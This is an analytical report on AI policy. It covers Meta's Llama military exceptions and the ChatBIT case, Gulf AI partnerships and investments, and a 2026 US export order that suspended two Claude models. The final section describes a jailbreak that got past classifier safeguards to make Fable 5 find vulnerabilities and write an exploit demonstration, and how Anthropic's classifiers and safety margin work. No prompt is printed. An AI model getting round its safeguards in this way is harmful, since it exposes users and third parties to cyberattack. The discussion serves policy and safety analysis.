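Meta's stated reason was national security. Clegg argued that the United States and other democracies would benefit if the world built on American open models, because Chinese ones could otherwise become the standard. Meyer (2024), in *Meta's military push is as much about the battle for open-source AI*, also saw a commercial and political motive. Some officials in Washington thought open weights helped China, and a model that the US military relies on is harder to restrict.

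Meta is open to the criticism that it has one rule for allies and another for everyone else. A company can reasonably choose which armies to help, but Meta presents the ban as a way to prevent death and injury, and those risks remain when the user is an ally. The exceptions are also hard to reconcile with the European exclusion. From September 2025, the French defence ministry could use Llama for military work, even though a start-up in Paris could not build a photo-captioning app on Llama 4.

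### ChatBIT and the limits of the ban

Three days before Meta announced the first exception, Reuters' *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (2024) reported that researchers linked to China's armed forces had adapted Llama. Meta had probably planned the announcement before the report appeared, since it could hardly have arranged fourteen partnerships over a weekend.

The main evidence was a June 2024 paper by six researchers at three institutions, two of which belong to the Academy of Military Science, the Chinese military's leading research body. According to The Japan Times (2024), they used Llama 2 13B, a fairly small model, to build ChatBIT, a tool for gathering and processing intelligence and supporting operational decisions. The Decoder's *Chinese military adapts Meta's AI model despite licensing restrictions* adds that they trained the model further on 100,000 military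 dialogue records.

Meta replied that military use violated its terms, which was true, but it had little power to enforce them. It could terminate the licence and demand that the researchers delete the weights, but a Chinese military institute has no reason to obey a California court. RSIS (2025), a school of international studies in Singapore, also concluded that the ban was hard to enforce once people could modify the model.

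The case shows that the ban did not stop these researchers, and outsiders found out only because they published. It is much weaker evidence of military harm, because Llama 2 was already a generation old when the paper appeared and the paper did not specify exactly what the tool was for. Pakistan Today's *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* quotes William Hannas, an analyst at Georgetown University, who doubted that anyone could keep China out. He pointed to the close collaboration between Chinese and American scientists, which a licence does not limit.

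The ban probably affected American contractors more, because they have assets and reputations to lose in a dispute with Meta. They were also the first to get an exception. Meta did not exclude China as a country from using Llama. The Llama 4 clause allows an ordinary software company in Shenzhen to use the multimodal models but bars a similar company in Lyon from using them.

### Hosted products that reached Europe late

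Companies have also held back hosted products and phone features because of European rules, but they generally released them later, once they had changed the product or the legal position had become clearer.

In June 2024 Meta postponed the European launch of its Meta AI chatbot when it paused training on users' posts. Ireland's data protection regulator welcomed the pause. The chatbot launched in the EU in March 2025, and Meta began training on adults' public posts there two months later.

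*Apple Intelligence.* Also in June 2024, Apple said it would withhold some of the iPhone's new AI features from the EU. It cited the Digital Markets Act, which requires the largest platforms to work with competitors' products, and argued that this requirement could endanger users' privacy and security. Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner, took the decision as an admission that the features would hinder competition. Apple Intelligence reached iPhones in the EU at the end of March 2025, five months after its American launch.

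Meta launched Muse, an AI agent that carries out tasks through a user's other accounts, in the United Kingdom in November 2026. It had first revised its terms in talks with the Competition and Markets Authority, which did not disclose which clauses had changed, according to Radar Digital's *Meta Muse arrives in the UK after changes required by the CMA* (2026). *Meta's UK rollout for its Muse AI agent* (Bambridge, 2026) found that the British terms make Meta responsible for more of the agent's mistakes than the American ones do. The EU launch followed on December 7, with a separate setting for whether Meta may use conversations to improve its models, according to GeekRadar's *Meta's Muse arrives in the EU with separate controls* (2026).

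In the Muse case, regulators got British users better terms than Americans have in return for the delay. A company that publishes weights has more reason to stay out of a country until the law is clear because, unlike Meta with Muse, it cannot revise its product after release.

### Open releases without country clauses

Both companies have since published models without territorial limits. The April 2026 preview of Tencent's Hy3, the successor to Hunyuan, still had geographic restrictions, but the full version came out on July 6 under Apache 2.0, an open-source licence that applies worldwide. VentureBeat's *Tencent's Apache-licensed Hy3 takes on GLM-5.2 at half the size* reports that the restrictions had hindered adoption and that open-model developers welcomed the change. Tencent (2026) now names the South Korean company Cafe24 among the partners offering the model.

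Tencent dropped the exclusion less than a month before the European Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models, which suggests that the AI Act was not its main concern. Competition for users seems a better explanation for the change, since a developer choosing between similar Chinese models had an easy reason to avoid the one with a country clause. Apache 2.0 is irrevocable, so Tencent cannot bring the restriction back for Hy3, though older models such as Hunyuan Image 3.0 came out under the old terms.

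Meta first moved away from open weights. In April 2026 it launched Muse Spark, which Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) described as proprietary and a clean break from Llama. Meta placed the model on the EU market on April 8, the day it was announced, according to its *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), a disclosure for EU regulators. Meta was willing to offer Europeans this new model immediately when it kept the weights private.

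Meta resumed open releases on August 10 with Muse Glimmer, a small multimodal model under Apache 2.0, according to Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026). European developers could therefore build on it without the restriction that still applies to Llama 4. The larger Muse Spark Open followed on October 15 under Meta's own licence. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) mentions commercial limits but no excluded countries, and Nebius, one of the companies hosting the model, is Dutch.

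Meta keeps its best model, Muse Wonder, closed. Alexandr Wang, its chief AI officer, said that for reasons of safety and capability "we will generally not open-source our most powerful models" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *Meta opens a weaker AI model while keeping the frontier closed*). Five weeks earlier Zuckerberg had called it "quite dangerous" for rivals to train more advanced models and not release them.

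Constantin points out that the AI Act rewards this split. It exempts free and open models from some documentation duties, but not models powerful enough to pose "systemic risk". The exemption suits Glimmer, but it is a less convincing motive for Muse Spark Open, because its licence has commercial limits and may not count as free and open under the Act.

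## Partnerships with Gulf states

Country lists and licences govern who may use a model, but a partnership gives the foreign party more, such as a stake in an American developer or a data centre full of American chips on its territory. AI companies have made their most disputed such deals with the United Arab Emirates (UAE), Qatar and Saudi Arabia. The three monarchies have state investment funds together worth trillions of dollars, cheap energy, and governments that can approve large building projects quickly. Freedom House, an American organisation that rates political rights, classes all three as "Not Free".

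The table compares three deals. Money flows into the Gulf in one of them and out of it in another.

| | Microsoft and G42 | Stargate UAE | Anthropic and Gulf funds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | April 2024 | May 2025 | July 2025, when Anthropic decided to seek the money |
| Arrangement | Microsoft bought a minority stake in G42 for $1.5 billion | G42 builds a data centre that OpenAI and Oracle run | Emirati and Qatari state-backed funds buy shares in Anthropic |
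| American chips on Gulf soil | Yes | Yes | Not part of the investment |
| Main US control | Chip licences and a binding assurance agreement | Chip licences | Review of foreign investments |
| State in late 2026 | Microsoft has spending plans to 2029 | Buildings for the first 200 megawatts finished | Anthropic listed on Nasdaq, with Gulf funds among its shareholders |

### Microsoft and G42

G42 is an Abu Dhabi technology group that runs data centres and develops AI. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is the UAE's national security adviser and a brother of its president. In January 2024 Mike Gallagher, who then chaired the House of Representatives' committee on China, asked the Commerce Department to consider trade restrictions on G42. He alleged that G42 worked with Huawei and other companies tied to the Chinese military. G42 denied the allegations, but it was already replacing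 Chinese equipment. Its chief executive, Peng Xiao, had told the Financial Times a month earlier that the company could not work with both the United States and China. In February G42's investment fund said it had sold its holdings in Chinese companies.

Microsoft announced its investment two months later. Its president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board, and G42 agreed to run its AI applications on Azure. The companies also signed an assurance agreement on security and responsible use, developed in consultation with both governments. Microsoft told Reuters that it could impose financial penalties on G42 for violations and enforce them through arbitration in London, without relying on Emirati courts. Such penalties are a real deterrent for a company with assets abroad, but they would not recover stolen model weights.

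Two Republican committee chairmen, Michael McCaul and John Moolenaar, asked the White House in July 2024 for an intelligence assessment of G42's links to China before Microsoft's partnership with G42 went further. They worried about a planned second phase, in which Microsoft might send advanced chips and model weights to the UAE. Microsoft said in November 2025 that the Biden administration had let it ship the equivalent of 21,500 of Nvidia's A100 chips to the country, and that the Trump administration had licensed the equivalent of another 60,400. The company put its total spending in the UAE from 2023 to 2029 at $15.2 billion, about ten times its original stake in G42.

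G42 began to retreat from Chinese suppliers before Microsoft invested in it, when it needed American chips and Congress was threatening to cut it off. Supporters of the investment cite the retreat as proof that partnership changes a partner's behaviour, but the timing suggests that the prospect of a deal and the threat from Congress probably both contributed.

### Stargate UAE

In May 2025 President Trump and the UAE's president unveiled plans for a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) calls it the largest such project outside the United States and says G42 would lead a consortium with American partners. A week later OpenAI announced Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt cluster on the campus that would use roughly as much power as one nuclear reactor produces. Nvidia, Cisco and the Japanese investor SoftBank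 are also partners.

The UAE accepted two main conditions in a framework agreement with the United States. It would tighten its rules to prevent the diversion of American technology, and it would build or finance data centres in the United States at least as large as those in the UAE. The chips still needed US export licences. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company, to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips each, provided they met security and reporting requirements. Because the department approves chips in batches, it can refuse the next batch if a buyer breaks the rules, but it has much less control over chips that are already running.

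Moolenaar warned in May 2025 that new chip deals in the Gulf without new safeguards would give China an opening. The abandoned AI Diffusion Rule would have capped the UAE's purchases. Phenomenal World (2026), a journal of political economy, described Trump's approach to the Gulf as transactional and aimed partly at "self-enrichment". Two weeks before the campus announcement, World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company linked to Trump's family, announced that the Abu Dhabi investment firm MGX would use World Liberty's digital currency for a $2 billion investment. Democratic senators called for an investigation. The New York Times found no evidence that either deal was offered in return for the other, and the White House denied any connection.

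The UAE was revising its plan for the AI data center campus after Iranian attacks, six people familiar with the matter told Reuters, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). Iran had named the campus as a target. Stan (2026) reported in September, in *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre*, that the UAE now plans a network of smaller, hardened sites instead of one site of ten square miles. Spreading out the computers limits the damage from a single strike, but it also means more buildings to guard and inspect. The connections between them are also more expensive, and they matter when thousands of chips train one model together.

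Nagraj (2026), in *UAE–US AI Campus*, reported on December 8 that G42's data-centre subsidiary, Khazna, had completed two buildings for the first 200 megawatts, which is a fifth of Stargate UAE and 4% of the campus. Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* reported that the site was entering commissioning, when engineers test the equipment before regular use. Zanon (2026), in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*, estimated that at full capacity the campus could use as much electricity as a quarter of the UAE's current demand. The energy that attracts American companies to the Gulf is plentiful now, but the UAE would have to build much more supply to run the whole campus.

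### Anthropic's refusal and the leaked memo

In 2024, the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX was selling its shares in Anthropic. CNBC reported that Anthropic would not accept Saudi Arabia as a buyer, citing national security. A company owned by Mubadala, an Emirati state fund, bought about $500 million of the shares. The money went to FTX's creditors, so the sale raised no capital for Anthropic, but it did give Anthropic an Emirati state shareholder.

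In July 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told staff in a Slack message that the company would seek investment from the UAE and Qatar. WIRED published parts of the message in *Leaked Memo Anthropic CEO Says the Company Will Pursue Gulf State Investments*. Amodei wrote that the money would probably enrich "dictators" and that he was "not thrilled about it". The American Bazaar also quotes him as saying, "I really wish we weren't in this position, but we are." But he thought "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a hard principle to run a business on.

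His main reason was the amount of capital available in the Middle East, which he estimated at more than $100 billion. He thought Anthropic would find it much harder to stay at the frontier without access to that capital. To limit the investors' influence, the company would seek narrow, purely financial deals, according to Particle.news' *Anthropic to Seek Gulf State Investments Despite Ethical Concerns*.

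Amodei still opposed large training clusters in the Gulf. He argued that governments that control the AI supply chain could use it to gain military power or pressure democracies. The distinction between clusters and investment is sound, because a government can seize a data centre on its territory, along with any model weights inside, while a minority stake gives it no such power. But Amodei acknowledged in the memo that investors who may join the next funding round have some soft power even without a vote, because the company wants to keep them happy. He expected that the largest investments might come with requests for more than shares, and proposed that Anthropic accept only what it could get without such concessions.

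He also expected accusations of hypocrisy. The Decoder's *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding* compared the memo with his earlier argument that democracies should set the terms on which powerful AI enters the world. Futurism's *So Much for Ethical AI* contrasted the memo with the human-rights principles in Claude's constitution, which describes how the model should behave.

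Amodei's defence was that a company can consistently argue for a rule that binds everyone and, if the rule fails, reluctantly do what its competitors do. Anthropic had wanted the whole industry to stay out of such deals. Once others took Gulf money, refusing it would have cost Anthropic capital and barely reduced the Gulf's influence over AI. This argument about competition is reasonable, but it doesn't limit which deals a company may copy. It would also have allowed Anthropic to build a data centre in Abu Dhabi, as OpenAI was doing, and only Amodei's separate argument about control of computing power rules that out.

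Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, objected to large-scale training in the Gulf, but the company has always been willing to sell to customers there, and Claude can still be run in the region's data centres. Microsoft said in November 2025 that it was using its chips in the UAE to provide access to models from several developers, including Anthropic.

### Gulf shareholders in Anthropic

The Qatar Investment Authority, a state fund, joined Anthropic's $13 billion funding round in September 2025, the same month Anthropic banned Chinese-owned customers. The fund invested again in the $65 billion round of 2026, according to Zawya's *Qatar’s QIA doubles down on Anthropic in $65bln funding round*.

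Mubadala and G42 are MGX's founding partners, and Sheikh Tahnoon is its chairman. *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain* (Varghese, 2026) reports that MGX co-led Anthropic's $30 billion round at a valuation of $380 billion, joined its $65 billion round at $965 billion, and bought more shares when the company went public in November 2026. At the closing price on November 19, MGX had an unrealised gain of about $20 billion, consistent with Amodei's prediction about who would profit.

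The size of MGX's stake is not public, but these figures give a rough lower limit. Anthropic was valued at just under $1.8 trillion at the end of that day, according to CNA's *GIC, one of Anthropic’s largest investors, to stay invested beyond IPO* (2026). MGX's stake must be worth more than its $20 billion gain, so it is more than about 1.1% of the company. US rules require a company going public to name anyone who owns more than 5% of a class of its voting shares. MGX probably owns well under 5%, because a stake of that size in the whole company would be worth about $90 billion. MGX would have had to pay about $70 billion for it, and the two private rounds raised only $95 billion from all investors. A Gulf fund can therefore own many billions of dollars of Anthropic without having to appear in the filing's table of principal shareholders.

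Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) describes limits on any outside shareholder's control. A company controlled by the seven founders has 50.1% of the votes on ordinary shareholder matters. A separate trust, whose members have no financial interest in Anthropic, generally elects a majority of the board. Anthropic's main business partners hold shares with no ordinary votes. The filing projected stakes of 14.7% for Amazon and 13.7% for Google, mostly in such shares, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026). A further $26 billion of non-voting shares was for seven technology companies, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Names Seven Buyers for Conditional $26 Billion Placement* (2026), so sovereign funds had no part in that sale.

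The shares Anthropic sold to the public, including those MGX bought, carry votes. But public shareholders cannot outvote the founders, even together, as long as the founders agree with one another. Formal control by a Gulf state is therefore not a realistic concern.

Informal influence is harder to dismiss. MGX also co-led OpenAI's $122 billion round and invested in xAI, so it can favour whichever developer is most accommodating. Its chairman also chairs the company building OpenAI's data centre in the UAE and is the UAE's national security adviser. An investment that is purely financial for Anthropic could still be part of the UAE government's strategy.

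US officials have limited power to examine such stakes. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, an interagency body, can review a small foreign investment in a sensitive technology company if the investor gets a board seat, access to non-public technical information or a say in important decisions. An investment without any of these generally falls outside the committee's powers, so the terms that protect Anthropic from its investors also tend to keep their investments out of government review.

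Anthropic's need for capital was a better reason for starting its relationship with Gulf funds than for extending it in November 2026. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that by October 2026 the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion, though it puts the company's commitments for computing power at roughly $800 billion, about six times its cash. Bloomberg reported that investors ordered nearly seven times as many shares as the company offered to the public, so other buyers would probably have replaced the Gulf funds by then. Amodei could not have known this in July 2025, when the company was far smaller.

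Government funds from outside the Gulf have attracted less criticism. CNA reported that Singapore's GIC is one of Anthropic's largest investors and plans to remain one. Critics of the memo objected more to particular governments, and to Amodei's own standard for judging them, than to state ownership itself.

### "Democratic AI" and the US export programme

In May 2025, OpenAI launched OpenAI for Countries, a programme for partnerships with governments. OpenAI offers to help build data centres in the partner country, adapt ChatGPT to local languages and needs, and set up a fund for local start-ups. In return, the partner invests in Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre project, including its American sites. OpenAI initially aimed for ten projects, and Stargate UAE was the first.

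The company presented the programme as a way to spread "democratic AI" and offer an alternative to authoritarian versions. It defined the term by principles such as people's freedom to choose how they use AI, free competition, and preventing governments from using AI to amass control. It said it would coordinate with the US government but did not require partner states to be democracies, so "democratic" describes the technology and its origin more than the state receiving it.

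That definition is coherent, but the UAE is a difficult first case for it. The country has no elected government and imprisons critics, and its national security adviser chairs the company building the data centre. If the definition includes preventing government control, OpenAI needs some way to detect and stop abuse by its partner. OpenAI's usage policies forbid unlawful surveillance, and it can cut off a customer of a hosted model. It has not published the safeguards in its Emirati contracts in enough detail for outsiders to judge them.

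The US government's AI export programme does not use democracy as a criterion for choosing partner countries. In July 2025 Trump ordered the Commerce Department to support exports of complete American AI packages, including chips, data systems, models, security measures and applications. Groups of companies propose a package and name the countries they want to sell to. Successful groups can receive federal loans, guarantees and diplomatic help, provided they comply with US export controls. In its AI Action Plan, published the same day, the White House offered the technology to "all countries willing to join America's AI alliance".

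The test is therefore political alignment. The UAE and Qatar pass it, and in January 2026 both also joined Pax Silica, a US-led group of countries that cooperate on AI supply chains. A government can pass by choosing American suppliers and guarding their technology, regardless of how it treats its own citizens. The US government can at least check whether a partner meets this standard, but the standard gives partners little reason to improve their human-rights records.

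### Would China have replaced American suppliers?

Supporters of the Gulf deals argue that a country refused by American companies will turn to Chinese ones. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, made this argument for the Abu Dhabi campus. It is plausible in general, since DeepSeek has large market shares in Belarus and Cuba, which American developers exclude. For the Gulf, the argument is not equally strong for chips and models.

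China could not have supplied a comparable campus in 2025. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the US export-control bureau, told Congress that June that Huawei would make at most 200,000 AI chips in 2025 and that most or all would go to Chinese companies. An American refusal would mainly have delayed the Gulf states' plans. The argument that a refusal would push them toward Chinese suppliers is stronger over ten years than over one or two, because a customer that waits for Chinese chips and builds its software around them is hard to win back.

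Partnership with American companies did not keep Chinese models out of the UAE, since they were already available to anyone. In September 2025, four months after Stargate UAE was announced, G42 and an Abu Dhabi university released K2 Think, a reasoning model built on Alibaba's open-weight Qwen. American chips in Abu Dhabi can help spread Chinese models as well as American ones.

The UAE has also given up Chinese suppliers only selectively. G42 removed Huawei equipment to get American AI chips, but the country's mobile operators kept Huawei in their 5G networks, even though the dispute over it helped stall a sale of American F-35 fighter jets. The UAE seems to have made a bargain about AI only, and it has not broken with China altogether.

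Gulf states can also turn to Europe, not only China, as an alternative to American developers. MGX is working with the French developer Mistral and France's public investment bank on up to 3 gigawatts of computing capacity in France, with priority access for Mistral. An American developer that refuses Gulf money may therefore strengthen a European competitor, which would be a commercial loss but a much smaller security concern than the one Sacks described.

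### Surveillance, diversion and dependence

Human-rights groups worry most about what Gulf governments would do with better technology. Human Rights Watch and Amnesty International have long campaigned for Ahmed Mansoor, an Emirati activist imprisoned since 2017. Researchers had earlier found an attempt to infect his phone with commercial spyware. In 2019 the New York Times reported that ToTok, a popular messaging app, was an Emirati spying tool, and the Associated Press found that G42 was the sole registered shareholder of the company behind it. ToTok's makers denied the report.

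Surveillance of this kind did not need a frontier model, but a capable model would make it cheaper by reading and summarising millions of intercepted messages that no agency has the staff to read. Companies reply that partnership gives them influence over safeguards. In September 2025, Microsoft cut off cloud services to an Israeli military intelligence unit after The Guardian reported that the unit was storing mass recordings of Palestinians' phone calls. The case shows that a supplier can act against a friendly government. But Microsoft learned of the problem from journalists, who have far less freedom to investigate in Abu Dhabi.

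*Diversion* means that chips or computing power end up with someone the licence excludes. Sacks dismissed the fear of smuggling because modern AI servers come in racks that weigh about two tons, which an inspector can count. He was probably right about a campus run by American companies, but counting racks does not reveal who uses them over the internet. A Chinese company could rent computing power in Abu Dhabi through an intermediary without any chips leaving the building. The US rule of November 2026 on remote access addresses this gap, but it relies on data-centre operators to identify their customers' ultimate parent companies.

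G42's chief, Peng Xiao, wants AI services to become an Emirati export, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026). If G42 succeeds, the operators in Abu Dhabi would have more customers to screen in many countries, including some where company records are poor.

Moving computing power abroad also makes developers more dependent on the host country. At present the UAE needs American chips more than American developers need Emirati data centers, so the US government can set conditions. If OpenAI ran a large part of its service from Abu Dhabi, the UAE could press for concessions by threatening to withhold electricity or permits. One gigawatt is too little to give it that leverage today, given how much developers are building in the United States. Five gigawatts, with the chips already installed, would put the UAE in a better bargaining position.

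## The US order to bar foreigners from two Claude models

The US government shaped AI partnerships in the Gulf by licensing exports of chips, which are physically shipped across borders. In June 2026 the Commerce Department applied the same body of law to two Claude models, which stay on servers while people use them remotely. Its order against Anthropic lasted 18 days, and the two sides settled before any court ruled on the dispute.

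### From launch to shutdown and back

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on June 9. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity work. Fable 5 had much stronger safeguards and was open to the public. It was available the same day through Anthropic's API and cloud platforms such as AWS and Microsoft Foundry, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases and Temporarily Suspends Claude Fable 5* (2026). Before the launch, Anthropic's staff, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable's safeguards. Freifeld reported that a person close to the company told Reuters the government had approved the release.

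The government then learned of a report by researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. The researchers had found a jailbreak, a way past Fable's safeguards, and used it to get the model to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

On Friday, June 12, at 5:21 p.m. in Washington, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. Anthropic now needed a licence to export or transfer either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located" (News Times, 2026). Lutnick cited an unacceptable risk that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models. He also threatened criminal penalties, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges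 Over AI Models*. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by Spencer Fane, a law firm that later represented a customer suing the government, puts the time Anthropic had to comply at roughly 90 minutes. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone that night and kept its older models running.

Anthropic and the administration were already in a legal fight. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts that in February and March, after Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, President Trump and Secretary of War Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk and barred defence contractors from doing any business with it. In August the judge called the government's record "slim" and its measures "illegal and baseless", according to Michigan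 Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). A separate case over another Pentagon rule was still pending at the time.

Anthropic's technical staff began meeting officials as soon as the order arrived. On June 26 Lutnick let organisations on an approved list use Mythos 5 again, and on June 30 he withdrew the controls on both models. Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on July 1.

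### Why a rule about foreigners shut out Americans

Lutnick's wording restricted access by both location and nationality, so it barred an American working in Paris as well as a French engineer working in Boston. Anthropic could have enforced the location restriction by geoblocking every country except the United States, but it had no means of enforcing the nationality restriction. With geoblocking alone, the company would still have been serving foreigners in the United States and risking prosecution.

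All users of a hosted model share the same pool of servers. Each request arrives with an account or API key, which may belong to an organisation with thousands of staff. If a hospital in Ohio builds Fable 5 into its records software, Anthropic can tell that a request came from the hospital, but not which nurse typed it or what citizenship that nurse holds. Checking passports would not fully solve the problem even for individual subscribers, because lawful permanent residents of the United States hold foreign passports but do not count as foreign persons.

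The worldwide shutdown resulted partly from the deadline, not only from the technology. With more time, Anthropic could have asked American companies to certify that only eligible staff would use the models, and restored access to those that agreed. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised developers and their customers to consider whether they needed internal controls for checking the nationality of AI users. Such checks would be expensive, and employers would have to sort their staff by citizenship for a general-purpose office tool.

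The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees, including those in the United States. Rozenshtein warned that a lasting control like this would make it very difficult for American laboratories to recruit the foreign researchers they depend on. The June 26 letter lifted the restriction for Anthropic's foreign staff, but only for Mythos 5, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). For four days, these employees could therefore legally work with Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, but not with the other version, whose safeguards the government wanted repaired.

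That letter also made it unnecessary to check individual users' nationality, because Lutnick named the organisations that could use Mythos 5 and exempted their foreign employees.

### Two accounts of the jailbreak

David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, gave the administration's account on X the day after the order. He wrote that a "highly credible trusted partner" of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated the jailbreak, and described the result as the "operability of a cyber weapon". According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*, he said the government had warned Anthropic and that Dario Amodei, its chief executive, had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. The blogger Reece (2026) quotes Sacks as adding that the administration had acted "reluctantly". Sacks denied that the earlier dispute with the Pentagon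 was the reason.

Anthropic described a much smaller problem. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the evening of the order, the company said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. It said the demonstration it had reviewed found a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known and that other public models could find without a jailbreak.

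Anthropic published more detailed tests on June 30 in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). It had found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Every model it tested, including the small and cheap Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the one demonstration of an exploit. If these results are right, a Chinese intelligence service could have got the same help from a Chinese model, and barring foreigners from Fable 5 did not deny them the ability that Amazon had demonstrated.

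These were Anthropic's own tests, but some outsiders supported its account. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, had seen Amazon's findings. She wrote that they concerned defensive security work, not mass exploitation, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, some from Nvidia and Adobe, asked the administration in a letter to lift the restrictions. The letter is weaker evidence about the jailbreak itself because they signed it two days after the order, before Anthropic published its tests.

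A better argument for the government than Sacks's description of a weapon is that a hole in Fable 5's safeguards might expose much more than Amazon's researchers extracted. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, and Anthropic itself says Mythos 5 can find and exploit vulnerabilities better than any other model and all but the most skilled people. A jailbreak of a weaker model can expose only that model's weaker abilities, so what other models can do is only part of the question.

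Anthropic's answer depends on how it built the safeguards. Fable 5 relies partly on classifiers, smaller AI systems that watch each exchange and block it if it looks dangerous. The company set them to block many harmless requests too, so that only requests that look clearly safe get through. It calls the blocked but probably harmless requests a safety margin, and says Amazon's method reached only into this margin. In its view, a serious failure would be a universal jailbreak, which unlocks a whole class of harmful abilities at once, and nobody had found one for Fable 5. But Anthropic expects that someone will eventually find universal jailbreaks, so its argument covers only the danger in June 2026.

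Officials have published no technical evidence for their view. In July, a House committee asked Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, about a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised the matter with the White House. Kessler said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks, according to S&P Global (2026). Asked who had done the evaluation, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body. Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers tested the original and improved safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, the department's own experts thought well of safeguards that the department had treated as inadequate.

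The claim that Anthropic refused to cooperate is harder to judge. The company openly disputed that the finding justified a recall, so it may well have declined to withdraw the model. A fix was possible, since Anthropic trained a new classifier during the shutdown that blocks the reported method in more than 99% of cases, though it also interrupts more harmless coding work. The order arrived three days after the launch, so unless Amazon had found the flaw earlier, Anthropic had very little time to fix it first.

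Personal relations seem to have mattered too. The programmer Willison (2026) quotes an Axios report in which a source familiar with the administration's thinking said that restoring access might simply require an "attitude fix". Hegseth publicly celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out. But the government also asked OpenAI that month to limit its next model to approved customers at first, which suggests that officials were worried about more than one company. Unlike the order to Anthropic, that request came before the model's release.

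### Is a model controlled technology?

According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Lutnick cited two legal grounds, a regulation on military-intelligence uses (15 CFR 744.22) and a section of the Export Control Reform Act on emerging technology (50 USC 4817(b)(1)). Both apply only if export law covers the models and letting a foreigner use them counts as exporting them.

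The Act defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use some other item. Model weights fit this definition best, as Rozenshtein argues, but customers never receive them. Mayer Brown notes that if Commerce meant to control the models themselves, and not just their weights or source code, it was doing so for the first time. Lutnick also did not say which other items the models were supposedly needed to develop, produce or use. The regulations' definition of technology includes the word "models", but the word has been there since at least 1996 and cannot have referred to systems like Claude.

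Commerce could instead argue that the models' answers are the controlled technology. Rozenshtein raises the possibility that working attack code might count as information necessary for using hacking tools that export law already covers. This theory would also explain why the government cared about a jailbreak. But most of what Fable 5 produces has nothing to do with hacking, and Lutnick's letter covers both models in full. A total ban is defensible on this theory only if Anthropic's classifiers can't separate the dangerous answers from the rest, so the legal question depends on the dispute over the jailbreak.

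The military-intelligence regulation covers any item subject to the export rules, so it could apply to the models even though they were not on the government's control list. The list's only entry for model weights came from the AI Diffusion Rule, which the government was not enforcing in June and deleted in November.

### Is using a model an export?

The government's case is weakest where it treats remote use of the models as an export. For more than a decade, Commerce had considered remote use of software a service, not an export. BIS took that position in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, and all three were still on its website when Lutnick sent his letter. A foreigner who sends Fable 5 a question receives an answer, but not the model's weights, source code or design.

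Within the United States, the deemed export rule applies only when someone "releases" technology or source code to a foreign person. Harvard Law Review points to a 2016 rule in which the Bureau of Industry and Security explained that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and that potential access to technology is not a release either, because neither necessarily reveals how the technology works.

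Commerce's best argument is that access gives away part of the technology if a laboratory can copy some of a model's abilities from its answers, a practice known as distillation. The department could cite Anthropic, which had accused Alibaba of large-scale distillation that same month.

Harvard Law Review responds by comparing models to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and convert it into object code, which computers run. Someone with enough patience can work backwards from object code to source code, but the deemed-export rule still doesn't cover object code. If the possibility of laborious copying does not make sharing object code a release, it is hard to see why it should make a model's answers one. Distillation also takes thousands of exchanges or more, so at most it would justify requiring a licence for bulk use, not for a tourist asking for a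 restaurant recommendation.

Anthropic researchers who work directly with the weights have access to the technology itself, and giving a foreign employee that access is probably a deemed export if the weights are controlled. Commerce's legal case was therefore stronger for the few hundred or few thousand people inside the company than for the millions of customers outside it.

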